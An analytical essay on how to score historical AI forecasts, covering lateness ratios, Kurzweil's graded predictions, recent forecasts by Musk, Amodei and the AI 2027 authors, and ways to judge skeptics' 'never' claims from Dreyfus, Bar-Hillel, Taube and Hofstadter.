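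The ratio also doesn't measure how many years late a forecast was. A three-month forecast that takes a year to come true has a ratio of 4, the same as the chess forecast, although it was nine months late and the chess forecast was thirty years late. The delay in years matters to someone deciding whether to train for a profession, but the ratio may be more useful for judging whether a forecaster tends to underestimate difficulty.

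Ratios of actual to predicted time are better averaged with the geometric mean. Suppose one forecaster's event takes four times as long as predicted and another's takes a quarter of the predicted time. The ordinary average of 4 and 0.25 is about 2.1, which would wrongly make the forecasters look too optimistic as a group. The geometric mean, here the square root of the product, is 1, meaning no overall bias in either direction.

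### Simon's "any work that a man can do"

In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People often quote this as a forecast of human-level AI by 1980. Muehlhauser found that in the same paragraph Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in several kinds of work, including some problem solving, some face-to-face services, and work in rough physical surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment. Muehlhauser therefore thinks it is unclear whether Simon meant human-level AI.

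The passage is a weaker defense of Simon than it seems. People can have a comparative advantage in some jobs even if machines are better at all of them. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary should still hire the secretary, because her time is worth more in court. Simon could consistently believe that machines would be able to do every job by 1980 and that people would still do the jobs where machines had the smallest advantage. He separated the two claims, introducing one with "Technologically" and the other with "Economically".

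In fairness, this should therefore be scored as two forecasts. The technological one was wrong, with a lateness ratio of at least 3.3 if human-level AI still hasn't arrived. The economic one did much better, since people were still driving the earth-movers and dealing with customers in person in 1980. But that was partly because no machine could do those jobs at all, which is not the reason Simon gave.

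Simon's 1957 talk contained an even broader claim, that machines would handle the whole range of problems the human mind has tackled "in a visible future". Muehlhauser finds the phrase unclear, although it sounds like a few decades. Because the claim has no date, anyone scoring it would have to guess one, and the score would depend on that guess.

### Minsky and the *Life* quotation

Brad Darrach's article about the Stanford robot Shakey, published in *Life* in November 1970, quoted Marvin Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being would exist in three to eight years. This would be among the worst forecasts in the history of the field. If human-level AI hasn't arrived by October 2026, even the eight-year end of the range has a lateness ratio of 7, and the midpoint has a ratio of about 10.

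Minsky denied it as soon as he saw it in print and sent out a long rebuttal. Other researchers had similar complaints. Bert Raphael, who spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said many of the direct quotations were imaginary or out of context. Muehlhauser also found errors. Darrach misspelled the robot's name throughout, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and said the machine could travel about the moon for months at a time, although it could barely get down a straight corridor.

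Armstrong and colleagues recommend ignoring what forecasters say afterwards about their own predictions, but this rule applies to only one of the two kinds of later statement that Minsky made. He denied having spoken the words, which is a claim about the evidence, and other people's testimony supports it. In an interview published in 1997, he also said that his view at the time had been "realism", in the spirit of John McCarthy's remark that an intelligent system would take from four to four hundred years. That is a memory of what he believed, so a scorer should give it little weight. Muehlhauser couldn't find Minsky endorsing McCarthy's remark before 1981.

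In 1967 Minsky wrote that "within a generation" few areas of intellect would remain beyond machines and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline fell between 1992 and 1997, and the forecast failed. If the problem is still unsolved, the forecast's lateness ratio is at least 2.0 to 2.4. Some people would say that the part about areas of intellect came true in the 2020s, which would fix the ratio at about the same figure.

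Minsky's forecast was therefore too early by a factor of either about ten or a little over two, depending on the quotation. The 1967 sentence is the one to score, because nobody disputes that he wrote it.

### Good's moving dates and McCarthy's wide range

The mathematician I. J. Good gave several dates and said how sure he was of some of them. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", provided that someone built it within a century. That means 13 to 30 years, or 1972 to 1989.

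In 1962 I. J. Good described a machine with a baby's latent intelligence, which people could educate and then ask to design a better machine. He guessed that this would happen in 1978. In 1965 he wrote that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not to be built in the twentieth century. By 1970 he expected one in about 1994, give or take ten years.

Between 1962 and 1970, Good's date moved sixteen years later, twice the eight-year shift of a forecaster who always says "twenty years away." He deserves some credit for noticing that his earlier guess was going badly and changing it. But the change was still too small, because 2004 also passed without an ultraintelligent machine. Part of the shift may come from the change in wording, since a "really useful artificial brain" could fall well short of an ultraintelligent machine.

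Good's 1959 guess is unusual because he expressed his uncertainty as a ratio. He allowed for a wait between two thirds and one and a half times as long as he expected. The actual wait has been at least 3.3 times as long as he expected, so his range was much too narrow.

A collection that included all four of his statements would count him four times. AI Impacts' rule of keeping only forecasts at least ten years apart would leave just the 1959 and 1970 statements. Even his latest forecast, of a 24-year wait, was less than half the fifty-year median in the 1972 survey of computer scientists.

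McCarthy's 1977 forecast of "five to 500 years" poses a different scoring problem. He said the field needed conceptual breakthroughs, which he put at 1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of a Manhattan Project, with the Einsteins first. A scorer who applies Armstrong's midpoint rule to the range gets 252 years, or about 2229, and would classify McCarthy as an extreme skeptic. The geometric mean of 5 and 500 is 50 years, which gives 2027. McCarthy gave neither date, and for a range this wide the scorer should record only the range.

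McCarthy may also have been more optimistic earlier. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, wrote in 1988 that McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. This account is second-hand, so it shouldn't count as a forecast, but it is a reason not to assume that the 1977 remark had been his view all along.

### Three ways to score a missed date

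A scorer can judge a forecast by whether the event happened by the deadline, how late it was, or only whether it happened at all, and these methods can give very different results. All rows in this table except chess are based on the assumption that human-level AI had not arrived by October 2026.

| Forecast | By the deadline | Lateness ratio | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957: chess champion in ten years | Wrong | 4 | Right |
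| Good, 1962: ultraintelligence in 1978 | Wrong | At least 4 | Open |
| Minsky, 1967: AI substantially solved in a generation | Wrong | At least 2 | Open, arguably right |
| Good, 1970: ultraintelligence around 1994 | Wrong | At least 2.3 | Open |
| McCarthy, 1977: five to 500 years | Open until 2477 | Anywhere from 0.1 to 9.8 | Open |

Forecasters do well under strict scoring if they choose distant deadlines. McCarthy has the best record in the table, but he gave his listeners the least information. Strict scoring would also have counted Kurzweil's chess forecast as a complete failure if Kasparov had lost in January 1999 instead of May 1997.

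The lateness ratio distinguishes near misses from large ones. But a scorer can calculate its final value only for events that have happened, and leaving out the other forecasts would remove the worst ones from the average.

The optimists' main defence counts a forecast as correct if the predicted event ever happened. On this standard, Simon was right about what computers could do and wrong only about when, since computers did become stronger than the world chess champion and machines have proved new theorems. The standard favours forecasters who make bold predictions without committing to dates.

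The defence works well against people who said that machines would never do these things. Simon understood in 1957 that they could, which Mortimer Taube still denied in 1961. It doesn't work against someone like Claude Shannon, who thought that machines smarter than people were a long way off, because he and Simon disagreed about timing. Conversable Economist similarly concludes that the predictions were not necessarily incorrect, but that the problems were harder than Simon and Newell thought, and that experts may be so excited about advances in their field that they understate the challenges.

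The "ever" standard also has the reverse of the flaw in impossibility claims, because a forecast that machines will do something "some day" can be proved right but never wrong. Judging skeptics by their "nevers" and optimists by their "some days" therefore guarantees that the optimists win every settled case.

### Kurzweil's 1999 predictions

Kurzweil's record has been checked more thoroughly than any other optimist's. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he described what the world would be like in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In his own 2010 review, he listed 147 predictions for 2009 and graded 115 (78%) as entirely correct, 12 (8%) as essentially correct, 17 as partially correct and three as wrong. People usually cite the 86% he gets by adding the first two groups.

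In an independent test, Armstrong and colleagues split the 2009 predictions into 172 statements and gave nine volunteers a randomly ordered list to assess. The volunteers made 531 assessments, marking 27% true, 15% weakly true, 14% weakly false and 32% false. They could not classify the other 11%. In total, 42% were true or weakly true, which rises only to 48% if the unclassified assessments are excluded.

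A second group of volunteers, on a website called Youtopia, judged the predictions more harshly. Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) puts their combined true score at 30% and their false score at 57%. These figures are less reliable because the group did not use randomised lists. Before recruiting any volunteers, Armstrong had checked ten predictions himself and found five at least partly true.

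Strict dating can't explain much of the gap between 86% and 42%. Kurzweil says that critics treat forecasts for a decade as forecasts for a single year, so that a technology arriving in 2011 counts as a miss, but the volunteers accepted anything that was true by 2011.

More of the disagreement over Kurzweil's score comes from the meaning of ordinary words. He had predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he counted this as correct because people carried small devices in their pockets and wore iPods as pins. He had also predicted that most portable computers would not have keyboards, and he counted MP3 players and cameras as computers. A small iPod is in a sense a wearable computer, but someone who read the prediction in 1999 would probably have expected something else. The volunteers were rightly told to judge whether the predictions would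 have been useful to a person planning their future in 1999.

The score also depends on how the grader divides the text. Graders have counted 108, 147 and 172 predictions in the same ten-year forecasts. One reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* cited Kurzweil's claim that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be conventional. The claim fails if counted whole, but splitting it in two gives one failure and one easy success, or 50%. Splitting can also hurt a forecaster, because if three statements depend on a fourth that is wrong, one mistake counts as four.

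Other readers suggested that some volunteers may not have known which products were already on sale in 2009. This would have lowered Kurzweil's score unfairly, but it seems unlikely to explain most of a gap of more than forty points.

Nobody has a good baseline for the 42%. A proper one would come from people who judged the same predictions in 1999. One reader remembered doing this in high school, marking agreement or disagreement in the margins, and hoped the book was still at home. Armstrong and colleagues find the 42% impressive because the predictions were often specific, and they take it as some confirmation of Kurzweil's method of extending exponential trends in computing. They are much less impressed by his self-assessment, which suggests to them that he doesn't make good use of feedback.

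Kurzweil's account of his record became more flattering over time. In an interview with Fortune (2017), he said that 78% of the predictions were correct "exactly to the year". His 2010 review claimed only that those predictions were true by the end of 2009, and many of them describe conditions that could have begun years earlier. He also admitted in the Fortune interview that he had wrongly expected self-driving cars by 2009.

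In the 2010 review he also says that most inventions fail because they arrive at the wrong time, and that he began studying trends for this reason. An inventor who relied on a forecast that was "essentially correct" but a few years early would have had the same timing problem.

His twenty-year predictions did worse. According to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, a later group of assessors rated 12% of his statements about 2019 true, 12% weakly true, 15% weakly false and 52% false. Many of the failed predictions involved virtual reality, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images so convincing that the caller would seem to be in the room.

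If Kurzweil is right about what will happen but too early, he might be ten years early on everything, or he might expect everything to happen in half the time it takes, a lateness ratio of 2. His predictions for 2009 can't be used to tell these errors apart, since both would make them come true in 2019. His predictions for 2019 would come true in 2029 under the first error and in 2039 under the second. Grading them in 2029 would therefore be informative, provided the assessors used the same list and the same instructions.

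### Musk on machines smarter than people

In 2020 Elon Musk, who later founded the AI company xAI, said he expected AI to be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. In April 2024 he told Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that AI smarter than the smartest human would probably arrive the next year, or within two years.

The deadlines were therefore the summer of 2025, the end of 2025 and April 2026. No machine was smarter than the smartest human across the board on any of these dates, though machines were by then outperforming the best people at many individual tasks. Scored strictly, that makes three misses, or two if we count the 2024 statement once.

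The lateness ratio is not yet very informative. By October 2026, 30 months had passed since Musk's forecast, which allowed about 24 at most, so the ratio will be at least 1.25. It will be 2 if such a machine arrives in April 2028 and 5 if it arrives in April 2034. Musk also said "probably", which a scorer could read as a 70% chance. That would give him a Brier score of 0.49, nearly twice as bad as the 0.25 for a 50% forecast, but much better than the 1 he would get if the scorer treated his statement as certain.

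### Amodei on AI-written code

On 10 March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a forecast with a much shorter deadline. He said at a Council on Foreign Relations event that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He added that in twelve months the world "may be" one in which AI writes "essentially all of the code" (Fortune, 2025).

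In a photo caption, *Fortune* wrote that, according to Amodei, AI would be writing all code by the same time the following year, leaving out his "may" and "essentially". The caption's version was wrong if anyone was still writing any code by hand on 10 March 2026, but Amodei's own sentence was so hedged that almost no evidence could prove it wrong. The 90% forecast is the one worth scoring, and its latest deadline was 10 September 2025.

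Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. Six months after the forecast, The Information took it to be about all code. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, chose what it called a charitable reading, that he was talking about Anthropic. Even on that reading, Redwood Research doubted that the forecast had come true seven months after his remark. By then, articles were claiming that Anthropic had reached 90%, which Redwood Research thought was a reasonable summary of what Amodei had said but not an accurate description of the company.

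A commenter in a forum thread headed *Dario Amodei* questioned whether the Anthropic reading was charitable, because AI might write a larger share of the code at companies doing routine work, where many programs are small variations on familiar patterns. Anthropic, though, has a strong incentive to use its own product. The commenter thought that Amodei was probably wrong but that the true figure could be quite high.

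Later evidence is more favourable to him. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, had not written any code for more than two months. He said AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the code across the company. Cherny was describing his own product, and Anthropic's own figure in June 2026 was lower: it said Claude had written over 80% of the code it merged in May. The two statements may use different measures, and "over 80%" could still mean 90%.

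Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) returned to the forecast after a year. The blogger had expected to laugh at it, but he concluded that although Amodei wasn't exactly right, AI might well be writing 90% or more of all new lines of code by then. He objected that much of this code belonged to programs that nobody would otherwise have written.

AI's share of code doesn't by itself show how much work programmers lose. Suppose programmers write 100 lines a day. If AI takes over 90 lines, its share is 90% and the programmers have lost most of that work. If they keep writing 100 lines and AI adds 900 lines of new software, its share is also 90%, but they have lost no work. *Fortune*'s 2025 article said the forecast could mean the loss of thousands of programming jobs, but a judge could mark the 90% as correct without learning anything about jobs.

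The forecast missed its deadline on the worldwide reading and probably on the Anthropic one. How late it was depends on the evidence the scorer accepts. By Cherny's claim, the event took under eleven months, about 1.8 times the six-month limit. By Daring Fireball's estimate, it took twelve months, twice the limit. A scorer who accepts neither would put the ratio at 3.2 in October 2026 and rising. Even then, the error is about a year, which is small next to Simon and Newell's error of thirty years.

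At Davos in January 2026, Amodei made another short-term forecast, suggesting that models might be six to twelve months away from doing most or all of what software engineers do. The outer deadline is January 2027. Before then, a scorer should decide what counts as "most" of an engineer's work, and whether to score what models can do or what companies use them for.

### AI 2027's grading of its own forecasts

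In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and several co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI progress that included measurable predictions for later that year. They graded those predictions and estimated that progress had run at about 65% of the forecast pace. They later revised this to "more like 75%".

The lateness ratio is the inverse of the pace, so progress at 65% of the expected speed takes 1/0.65, or about 1.5, times as long. At 75%, the ratio is about 1.3. An event that the scenario put 24 months after publication would take about 37 months at the slower pace and 32 at the faster one.

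This estimate assumes that the pace stays the same, which the authors did not expect. Their scenario has AI speeding up AI research, so a small early delay could grow if the speed-up starts late, or shrink if it is stronger than they thought. The estimate also covers less than a year of progress, and the authors chose which predictions to measure and how to average them. Still, they gave themselves an unflattering score while most of the forecast was still open, and other people can check that score against the same predictions. Kurzweil's critics had to wait ten years to grade his predictions, and then had to argue about what the wording covered, such as whether an iPod counted as jewellery.

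## Judging claims that a machine will never do something

Kokotajlo and his co-authors could grade their own forecasts within a year because they had written down quantities and dates. People who say a machine will never do something usually give neither, so a judge first has to work out what would prove them wrong.

Retellings make these claims harder to judge. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who taught at MIT, was the best-known early critic of AI, and in 1967 he lost a game of chess to a computer. According to CASTAC, a blog on the anthropology of technology, he had believed a computer could not beat a human, even a child. In an oral history quoted on Chessprogramming wiki's *Mac Hack* page, Richard Greenblatt, who wrote the winning program, remembered Dreyfus saying something to the effect that computers would never be any good at chess.

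*Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) reported that a ten-year-old novice had beaten a chess program by Newell, Simon and J. C. Shaw in 35 moves in October 1960. People retelling the story turned this one result into a forecast about all programs and all children. Dreyfus did make forecasts in the same report, but they are harder to summarize in a sentence.

### Three readings of "never"

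The judge should therefore start from the original wording, with enough of the surrounding text to see what argument it belongs to, and then write out what the claim could mean. Most claims have at most three readings:

- **Any machine:** no machine will ever do this, however people build it.
- **Methods of the day:** no machine built with the methods people were using at the time will do it.
- **Understanding:** a machine may behave as if it can do this, but it won't really understand what it is doing.

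A claim that a machine will never do something can mean that no machine ever will, or only that no machine using the methods of the time will. A judge should assess the two readings separately, because different evidence bears on each. A single success by any machine refutes the first. It refutes the second only if the machine used those older methods, so the judge has to list them, and should take the list from the skeptic's text. Otherwise a defender can always find some new ingredient in the machine that succeeded and argue that the claim still holds.

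If "a machine will never do this" means that a machine will never understand what it is doing, nothing the machine does can refute it. It may be a true and important claim about minds, but it is no use as a forecast of what machines will do.

A reading also has to fit the text, so any reading the skeptic explicitly rejected is excluded, even if it would be easy for his critics to refute or for his supporters to defend.

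### Getting a forecast out of a philosophical argument

Philosophers often argue that AI is impossible without saying what we would or wouldn't observe if they were right. Armstrong and colleagues think that a judge can usually still extract a forecast, either from the argument or from the intuitions behind it. The judge looks for the most reasonable version of the claim that evidence could contradict, then for the hidden assumptions it depends on. The philosopher may reject the resulting forecast, but Armstrong and colleagues accept this because they want to test more of the philosophical literature.

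For example, the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that a theorem of Kurt Gödel's shows that no machine could match a human mind. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system containing arithmetic has a sentence that amounts to "this system cannot prove this sentence". The system cannot prove it without contradicting itself, but a person looking at the system from outside can supposedly see that it is true.

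That sounds like the any-machine reading, but it doesn't limit how well a machine might perform at anything else. Armstrong and colleagues extract a weaker forecast, that self-reference will be a problem with advanced AIs. They also find that Lucas implicitly treats a real computer program as something like a perfect logician that knows everything its axioms imply, when it may be more like a person, who contradicts himself and carries on. Lucas and his critics disagree about whether a program resembles the logician or the person, which is a narrower question than whether machines can think.

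The reworded claim, "Self-reference will be a problem", leaves out much of what Lucas claimed. A single bug could make it true, and Lucas would then get credit for a prediction he didn't make.

Armstrong and colleagues' other example is John Searle's Chinese room, from 1980. Searle imagined himself locked in a room, following written instructions for answering questions in Chinese, a language he doesn't know. From outside, the answers look like those of someone who understands Chinese. Searle said that nobody in the room does, and that a computer running the same instructions wouldn't either. He allowed that a machine might behave exactly like a human being, so his claim can only be read as one about understanding. They still extract three forecasts from the arguments around the thought experiment.

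| Forecast extracted from Searle | Their verdict in 2014 | How it looks in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophical progress on how symbols get their meaning may help people design better AI | Correct | Hard to fail, because of "may"; language models improved without any agreed theory of meaning |
| Researchers who credit simple symbol-manipulating programs with understanding will not succeed that way | Correct | Still correct |
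| A project that uses brain-like components is more likely to succeed than one that copies what the mind does | Too early to judge | Depends on "brain-like": the leading systems are neural networks, but they run on ordinary digital chips |

The verdict on the first forecast is too favorable. Armstrong and colleagues cite the move away from hand-written symbolic rules as proof of both of their successes, but the move shows only that the old approach failed, not that philosophers helped to replace it.

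"The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions" (2014) warns that its own method risks a trick Schopenhauer described for winning arguments, which is to stretch your opponent's claim until it is easy to attack and shrink your own until it is easy to defend. Hindsight makes it easy to do this by accident. By 2014 it was well known that symbolic AI had been in decline since the 1980s, so a sympathetic reader of Searle would naturally find that forecast in his paper. It would be safer to have one sympathetic and one hostile reader extract forecasts separately, and to score only the forecasts both of them found.

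Someone who argues that a machine will never do something can also switch between a strong claim and a weak one. Papert (1968), an AI researcher at MIT, angrily accused Dreyfus of this in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. Dreyfus had argued that a machine betting on horses could not consider every relevant fact, such as whether a horse was allergic to goldenrod or the jockey had just quarrelled with the owner, and so would sometimes do worse than an intelligent human. Papert replied that the same is true of any person who isn't superhumanly quick and well informed. In his view, Dreyfus had shown that machines cannot have infallible intelligence, but criticised AI researchers as if he had shown that machines cannot have ordinary intelligence.

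### What Dreyfus claimed in 1965

Dreyfus wrote his report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military. He quoted Simon and Newell's ten-year forecasts and hoped that researchers would meet in November 1967 to compare them with reality. He also reviewed progress in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. In the first three he found early success on simple tasks, followed by unexpected difficulties. He thought pattern recognition had produced no easy successes even at the start.

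Dreyfus attributed the difficulties to programs lacking certain human abilities. A chess player notices that a rook is undefended, and only then works out what to do about it. Dreyfus called the noticing "zeroing in" and the working out "counting out". Programs could only count out, which soon becomes hopeless because the number of possible lines of play grows so fast. He thought people zero in by using information at the edge of their awareness, just as we may notice a clock's ticking only when it stops. He added that people, unlike programs, can pick out what is essential in a problem and leave a meaning vague until it matters.

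Dreyfus then sorted intelligent activity into four areas, and said how far digital computers could go in each.

| Area | Examples | Prospects for a digital computer |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Memory games, word-by-word translation | Good |
| Non-formal | Riddles, translating natural language, recognising varied and distorted patterns | None |
| Simple formal | Tic-tac-toe, checkers, reading a typed page | Good |
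| Complex formal | Chess, go, proofs in mathematics that no fixed procedure can settle | Small |

Hubert Dreyfus thought that significant progress in the non-formal and complex formal areas would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", whose only existing prototype was the human brain. He also thought that digital computers were near the limit of what they could do.

Dreyfus's claim was about digital computers, and he thought people might eventually build non-digital machines with the missing abilities. He wrote that the only question worth discussing at the time was how far people could program a digital computer to play games, read sentences and recognise patterns, and he set aside whether robots could be conscious or fall in love. Someone who defends Dreyfus today by saying that language models don't really understand language is therefore defending a different claim.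 Papert, who disagreed with Dreyfus about almost everything, also took him to be talking about what machines could do, and warned that discussions of the subject slide very easily into whether machines have inner experience.

The remaining claim is about digital computers. Dreyfus may have meant either the hardware, in which case the claim covers everything that runs on a digital chip, or the way people programmed it in 1965.

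### The game against Greenblatt's program

Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play Greenblatt's program, MacHack VI, and enjoyed reporting that the program trounced him. According to the Computer History Museum's *Getting Going*, MacHack VI became the first computer to play against a person in a tournament in 1967, and it earned a rating of 1400, about the level of a good high-school player. Dreyfus, by contrast, called himself a rank amateur in his 1972 book, and the chess coach who annotated the game in *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* (2017) thought he was a beginner.

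An AI newsletter reprinted the game, adding only a phrase from the 1965 report, in which Dreyfus had said that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Dreyfus replied that this was a statement of fact, not a prediction.

The sentence is in the present tense, which supports him, but it may still have been false when he wrote it. The Computer History Museum describes a program by a group of MIT students that could beat amateurs by the time the students graduated in 1962, although it doesn't say how good the amateurs were.

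Papert rejected the distinction. He asked whether Dreyfus would have written the sentence had he known that a strong program was about to appear. The question is fair because Dreyfus used the weakness of chess programs as evidence that the boundary was near. The game therefore damaged his evidence more than his forecast, since programs could beat a beginner in 1967 and still have "small" prospects in chess.

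Papert's better argument was a dilemma that left Dreyfus unable to say where the boundary of machine ability was. Dreyfus had said that there would be no significant developments in computer chess, and Greenblatt's chess program was either significant or not. If it wasn't, then machines could reach ordinary human ability without crossing Dreyfus's boundary, and researchers who hoped for ordinary ability were not deluded. If it was, Dreyfus's method had put the boundary in the wrong place.

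Dreyfus could have made his claim about chess more precise by naming a level of play. Programs reached a good high-school standard in 1967, beat a grandmaster in a tournament game in 1988, and beat the world champion in a match in 1997. They would have reached any level he named, up to the best human play, within 32 years of his 1965 paper.

### Right about the methods of his time?

Muehlhauser found that historians disagree sharply about Dreyfus. Pamela McCorduck's history of AI gave him the impression that Dreyfus made poor arguments, knew little about the state of the field, and deserved to be ignored. Papert held a similar view, and noted that nearly all the experiments Dreyfus cited were early work that had already appeared in anthologies. Muehlhauser expected to agree with McCorduck, but after reading Dreyfus's 1965 report he concluded that Dreyfus had been largely correct about the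 AI of the 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons.

This verdict depends on reading Dreyfus's claims as being about the programming methods of his time. Muehlhauser thinks Dreyfus used language sloppily, and that by "digital computer" he meant one programmed in the style of the day, with explicit symbols and rules. Muehlhauser points out that Claude Shannon used such terms in a similarly narrow way. But Dreyfus also wrote that a digital computer lacks tolerance for ambiguity "by definition", which sounds like a claim about the machine itself.

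Armstrong and colleagues take Dreyfus's words more literally and disregard his later statement that he had never called AI achievements impossible. They call his criticisms astoundingly prescient for 1965 but say he went wrong by pushing them to extremes, since by 2014 digital computers could beat everyone at chess, translate most passages understandably and win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*.

The methods reading gets a different verdict for chess and for language.

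Dreyfus's argument failed in chess. He had argued that a program using rules of thumb would eventually reach a limit of principle. To play well, it would need a definition of "danger", but whether a piece is in danger depends on who is ahead, who is attacking and whether checkmate is possible, and some of those depend on which pieces are in danger. Deep Blue avoided the problem by counting out, or searching through possible moves, which Dreyfus had thought hopeless. The method was old, but Deep Blue could examine up to about 200 million positions a second. Papert had complained in 1968 that Dreyfus never asked whether a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do better. Muehlhauser notes that a Samsung Galaxy S6 phone does arithmetic 2.9 million times as fast as the IBM 704, which ran one of the chess programs Dreyfus discussed.

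Armstrong and colleagues credit Dreyfus with predicting that decent chess computers were still a long way off. This is generous, since Greenblatt's program was playing decent chess within two years, although computers took another thirty to reach the top level.

Dreyfus did much better on language. He argued that a word's meaning depends on its context, which consists of other words whose meanings are just as unsettled. A program that had to settle every meaning before it could settle any would be stuck in a circle. Programs built from dictionaries and grammar rules never solved this problem well. The neural networks behind today's language models give every word a rough numerical representation and repeatedly adjust each one based on the others, so they don't have to settle one word first. This is close to the gradual narrowing of vague meanings that Dreyfus thought only people could do.

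But the networks run as programs on digital computers, so the hardware reading failed in language as well. Shannon had given the reason in 1961, in the same discussion from which Dreyfus quoted his suspicion that pattern recognition and translation would need a new kind of machine. No single component of that machine would have a simple, describable job, which is a fair description of a neural network. But Shannon also said that a digital computer with enough memory can imitate any machine that people can describe in full.

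### Taube, Bar-Hillel and Hofstadter

Mortimer Taube's argument was simpler than Dreyfus's. He claimed that translation requires intuition and that computers can't have it. Muehlhauser, who gave up on Taube's 1961 book after four chapters, reports that Taube based the first claim on the fact that the elements of different languages don't match one to one. Taube gave little support for the second beyond an appeal to Gödel.

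Taube's claim has turned out to be false if it covers any machine, and there is no obvious way to read it as a claim about particular methods, because an argument from Gödel would apply to every program. If machines translate without intuition, as a defender could argue, then translation doesn't require intuition and Taube's premise was false.

Taube also seems to have argued that machine learning is impossible, though Muehlhauser found his chapter on it hard to follow. If so, Taube contradicted himself by admitting that some programs had already learned to play games such as checkers.

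Yehoshua Bar-Hillel deserves more attention because he worked on machine translation and stated a test. In a 1960 survey of the field, he argued that fully automatic translation as good as a good human translator's was not a reasonable goal. His example was the sentence "The box was in the pen," from a short story about a boy who looks for his toy box and finds it. An English reader knows that the pen is a playpen, since toy boxes don't fit inside writing pens. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer work this out. He thought a machine would need a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary, and he dismissed that idea as a fantasy.

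Bar-Hillel's colleagues were reaching similar conclusions. Dreyfus reports that five US government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation in ten years, and that in 1963 Anthony Oettinger, who produced the first mechanical dictionary, called the outlook for fully automatic high-quality translation "grim". But Bar-Hillel was not pessimistic about every technology. In 1959 he passed on an estimate that a reliable and versatile machine for reading print was about five years away. Dreyfus noted that it hadn't arrived by 1965.

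Current language models interpret Bar-Hillel's sentence about the pen correctly, but this proves little by itself, because the example is so famous that it was probably in their training text. Better evidence comes from the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test that the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed in 2011. It uses many sentences that can only be understood with a little knowledge of the world, and by 2019 language models were scoring above 90% on it. The universal encyclopedia turned out to be feasible in a form Bar-Hillel didn't consider, as a network trained on an enormous amount of text.

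The broader claim about quality is harder to settle. In 2018 Microsoft researchers announced that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as professionals did. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk then showed professional translators whole documents instead of single sentences, and the translators clearly preferred the human versions. Language models have improved translation a lot since then, but the organisers of the field's main annual contest still subtitled their 2024 report *The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet*. People now use unedited machine translations for everyday text in the major languages. Bar-Hillel's doubts still have some force for literature and for languages with little written text to learn from.

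In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no chess program would be able to beat everyone. He thought a program that good would have to be generally intelligent, and might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. He was therefore predicting that a machine that only played chess could not beat every human, while allowing that a generally intelligent one might.

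Deep Blue did nothing but play chess, so its match win over Kasparov in May 1997 disproved this claim. Hofstadter had already conceded the point in February 1996, after Deep Blue won a single game against Kasparov. He told *The New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't.

| Claim | As worded | On the kindest reading the text allows |
|---|---|---|
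| Bar-Hillel, 1960: no fully automatic translation of high quality | Fell for the pen example and much everyday text; open for the rest | Stands for programs with only a dictionary and a grammar |
| Taube, 1961: no translation by computer | Fell | Fell |
| Dreyfus, 1965: digital computers have small prospects in chess | Fell by 1997 | Fell by 1997 |
| Dreyfus, 1965: digital computers cannot translate natural language | Fell to neural networks | Stands for programs with hand-written rules |
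| Hofstadter, 1979: no chess-only program will beat everyone | Fell in 1997 | Fell in 1997 |

If Bar-Hillel's claim counts as disproved, all five claims have been disproved as worded, and three even on the most charitable reading. Neither figure measures how often skeptics are wrong, since people still discuss these claims partly because machines later contradicted them. The same is true of the claims in Arthur C. Clarke's collection.

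### Counting claims that can only lose

A claim that a machine will never do something can be proven wrong but not right, so a fair count has to include the claims that are still open. If machines have refuted four claims out of ten, counting only the resolved ones gives an error rate of 100%, even though only 40% of all the claims have been refuted so far.

The 40% figure is also flawed because it gives a claim made last year the same weight as one made sixty years ago. A better measure is the number of refutations divided by the total years the claims have stood. If all ten claims were made sixty years ago and four were refuted after 20, 30, 40 and 50 years, those four stood for a total of 140 years and the other six have stood for 360. That makes four refutations in 500 claim-years, or 0.8% a year. Leaving out the surviving claims would give four in 140, or 2.9% a year.

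At 2.9% a year, only about 18% of claims would last sixty years, compared with about 62% at 0.8% a year. In the collection, 60% lasted that long, which is close to the result expected at the lower rate.

The calculation assumes that claims fail at a steady rate, which is doubtful because one invention may disprove several of them. Neural networks disproved both Taube's and Dreyfus's claims about translation, so a judge who counts these as two independent failures is counting much of the same evidence twice. It also matters whether anyone was trying to build the machine. After the US government cancelled its funding for machine translation in 1966, the claim that it was impossible was unlikely to be disproved for some years, so the skeptics shouldn't get full credit for those years.

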